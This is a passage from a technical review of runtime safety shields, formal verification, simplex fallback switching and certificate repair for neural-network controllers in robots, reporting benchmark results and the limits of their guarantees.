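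Uncertain perception leaves even fewer actions to choose from. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) receives a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. If an obstacle could be on the left or on the right, there may be no action that is safe in both cases. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about a million for 20 states, so it can be more practical to compute the shield's response only for the sets that occur.

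### Running the shield only where it is needed

Checking every action with a shield can require a lot of computation. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured this in Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent avoids obstacles on its way to a target. Running the shield at every step made an episode 31 to 40 times slower, though the shield changed only 5 to 11 percent of the actions.

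If the offline analysis shows that every action the policy can take in some region is safe, the shield has nothing to change there. Corsi and colleagues use this as follows:

1. The sampling method ε-ProVe divides the input space into regions that are probably safe and regions that may be unsafe.
2. The solver Marabou checks the probably safe regions and moves any that contain a violation to the unsafe group.
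3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, about 60,000 on average, into fewer, larger boxes. These boxes can include safe states, so the shield may run more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.
4. At run time, the shield runs only when the input lies in one of these boxes.

They applied this to five policies that had no collisions in 100 trials each, although a verifier had found unsafe inputs for all five. The offline analysis took about two hours per policy. The shield then ran at 29 to 45 percent of steps, and episodes were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. On a second task, robot navigation without a map, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. They skipped Marabou's check for that task, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

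Policies built on large vision and language models are too big for this analysis. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the policy into two networks. A large network turns the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons chooses the action from these numbers and the readings of simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances.

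They verify only the small network, but the result holds for any numbers the large network outputs. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had to estimate from samples how far the numbers at their interface could move.

The table shows the simulation results. The VLA controller is built on a vision-language-action model pretrained to turn images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Actions replaced | Violations without / with shield | Success without / with shield |
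|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% / 0% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA controller | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% / 0% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% / 0% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

The number of interventions depends on the size of the certified region, how often the policy enters the uncertified region, and what it does there. The VLA controller had a larger certified region than the custom one, but the shield replaced its actions about nine times as often, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

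The formal guarantee is weaker than the zeros in the table suggest. The certificates come from ε-ProVe alone and allow up to 0.5 percent of the certified region to be unsafe, and the policy may visit the unsafe part often. If it visits some inputs 100 times as often as uniform sampling would, Corsi and colleagues' bound allows a violation rate of 39 percent for the custom indoor controller. For now, the tests are better evidence of safety than the bound.

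They also tested a version of the indoor policy on a physical Stretch robot without retraining it. Over 18 episodes, the robot collided in 27.8 percent of runs without the shield and in none with it. The success rate was 61.1 percent in both cases, and the shield was active in 7.8 percent of steps. With so few runs, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15 percent.

### Recomputing the sets from the current state

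A list of cells doesn't help when the state lies outside all of them. Suppose the cart's track is safe up to 1.5, and a gust pushes the cart to a measured position of 1.1. The network has just output −1.1, so the current action is known and the tool needs action sets only for later decisions. With the same limits on wind and sensor error as before, the cart will next be between 0.43 and 0.67. That range is back inside the invariant, so the network can keep control.

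*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this kind of real-time reachability as a basis for simplex switching. The tool could compute every state the system can reach if the network acts once more and then the fallback takes over. If any of those states is unsafe, or the calculation doesn't finish in time, the fallback takes over immediately.

Starting from a small box around the measured state also keeps the computed sets tight. Shen and Chou use DiffReach in this way to plan a robot's motion. Their planner samples many action sequences, computes the reachable states for each, and penalises sequences whose sets are too large or touch an unsafe region. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, and the planner then replans from the new state.

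On a Kuka robot arm pushing a T-shaped object, the planner ran about ten times per second, or five times with an extra step that refines the best plan. This hardware test was a demonstration without a measured success rate. The planner penalises unsafe plans but doesn't forbid them, so a separate check would have to reject the chosen plan if its reachable set is unsafe. The guarantee applies only to the learned plant model.

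### Obstacles that appear after deployment

A new obstacle can invalidate a proof even if the plant and sensors behave as expected. A shield can steer the system around the obstacle, but has to do so on every run. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead repair the proof once. They draw a box around the obstacle and look for a new barrier function inside it, starting with the last layer of the neural network that represents the old barrier function. If this isn't enough, they also adapt the policy inside the box.

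On one simulated benchmark, repairing the proof for a single obstacle took 68 seconds. Over 200 runs, a shield intervened 622 times and used 270 seconds of computation, so the repair saves computation time after about 50 runs. With three obstacles, the repaired controller succeeded in every run and the shielded one in 97 percent. But on a pendulum task, the first repair took over 15 minutes. Until a repair is complete, the system needs a shield or has to stop.

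### Trusting the fallback and the filter

The main criticism of these mechanisms is that they need proofs too. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues write that methods that combine policies with safety certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden" and add modelling assumptions.

The Turtlebot3 filter of Marzari and colleagues uses a model that conflicts with their equations of motion for the robot. In those equations, turning changes only the robot's heading, but the filter's condition assumes that turning immediately changes the distance to the obstacle. The filter may therefore select a turn when, according to the equations, only a change in forward speed would satisfy the condition.

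The usual reply is that the fallback can be far simpler than the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that the two controllers don't need the same functionality. The pendulum's fallback has four parameters, while its network has 769. A ground robot's fallback may only have to stop the robot. The fallback's proof can also use a more cautious plant model. For example, an engineer can assume very poor tyre grip and accept a long braking distance, although the same assumption might make it impossible to prove the network safe.

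This reply is convincing for the fallback but less so for the filter. To avoid unnecessary interventions, a filter needs an accurate model up to the edge of the safe set. If the filter uses the same model as the offline proof, one error can undermine both the filter and the proof.

The filter and the policy may also share a faulty sensor. If the cart's sensor reads 0.5 too high, a filter that keeps the reading in [−1, 1] lets the cart go as far as −1.5. The Stretch robot's guarantee likewise requires calibrated safety sensors.
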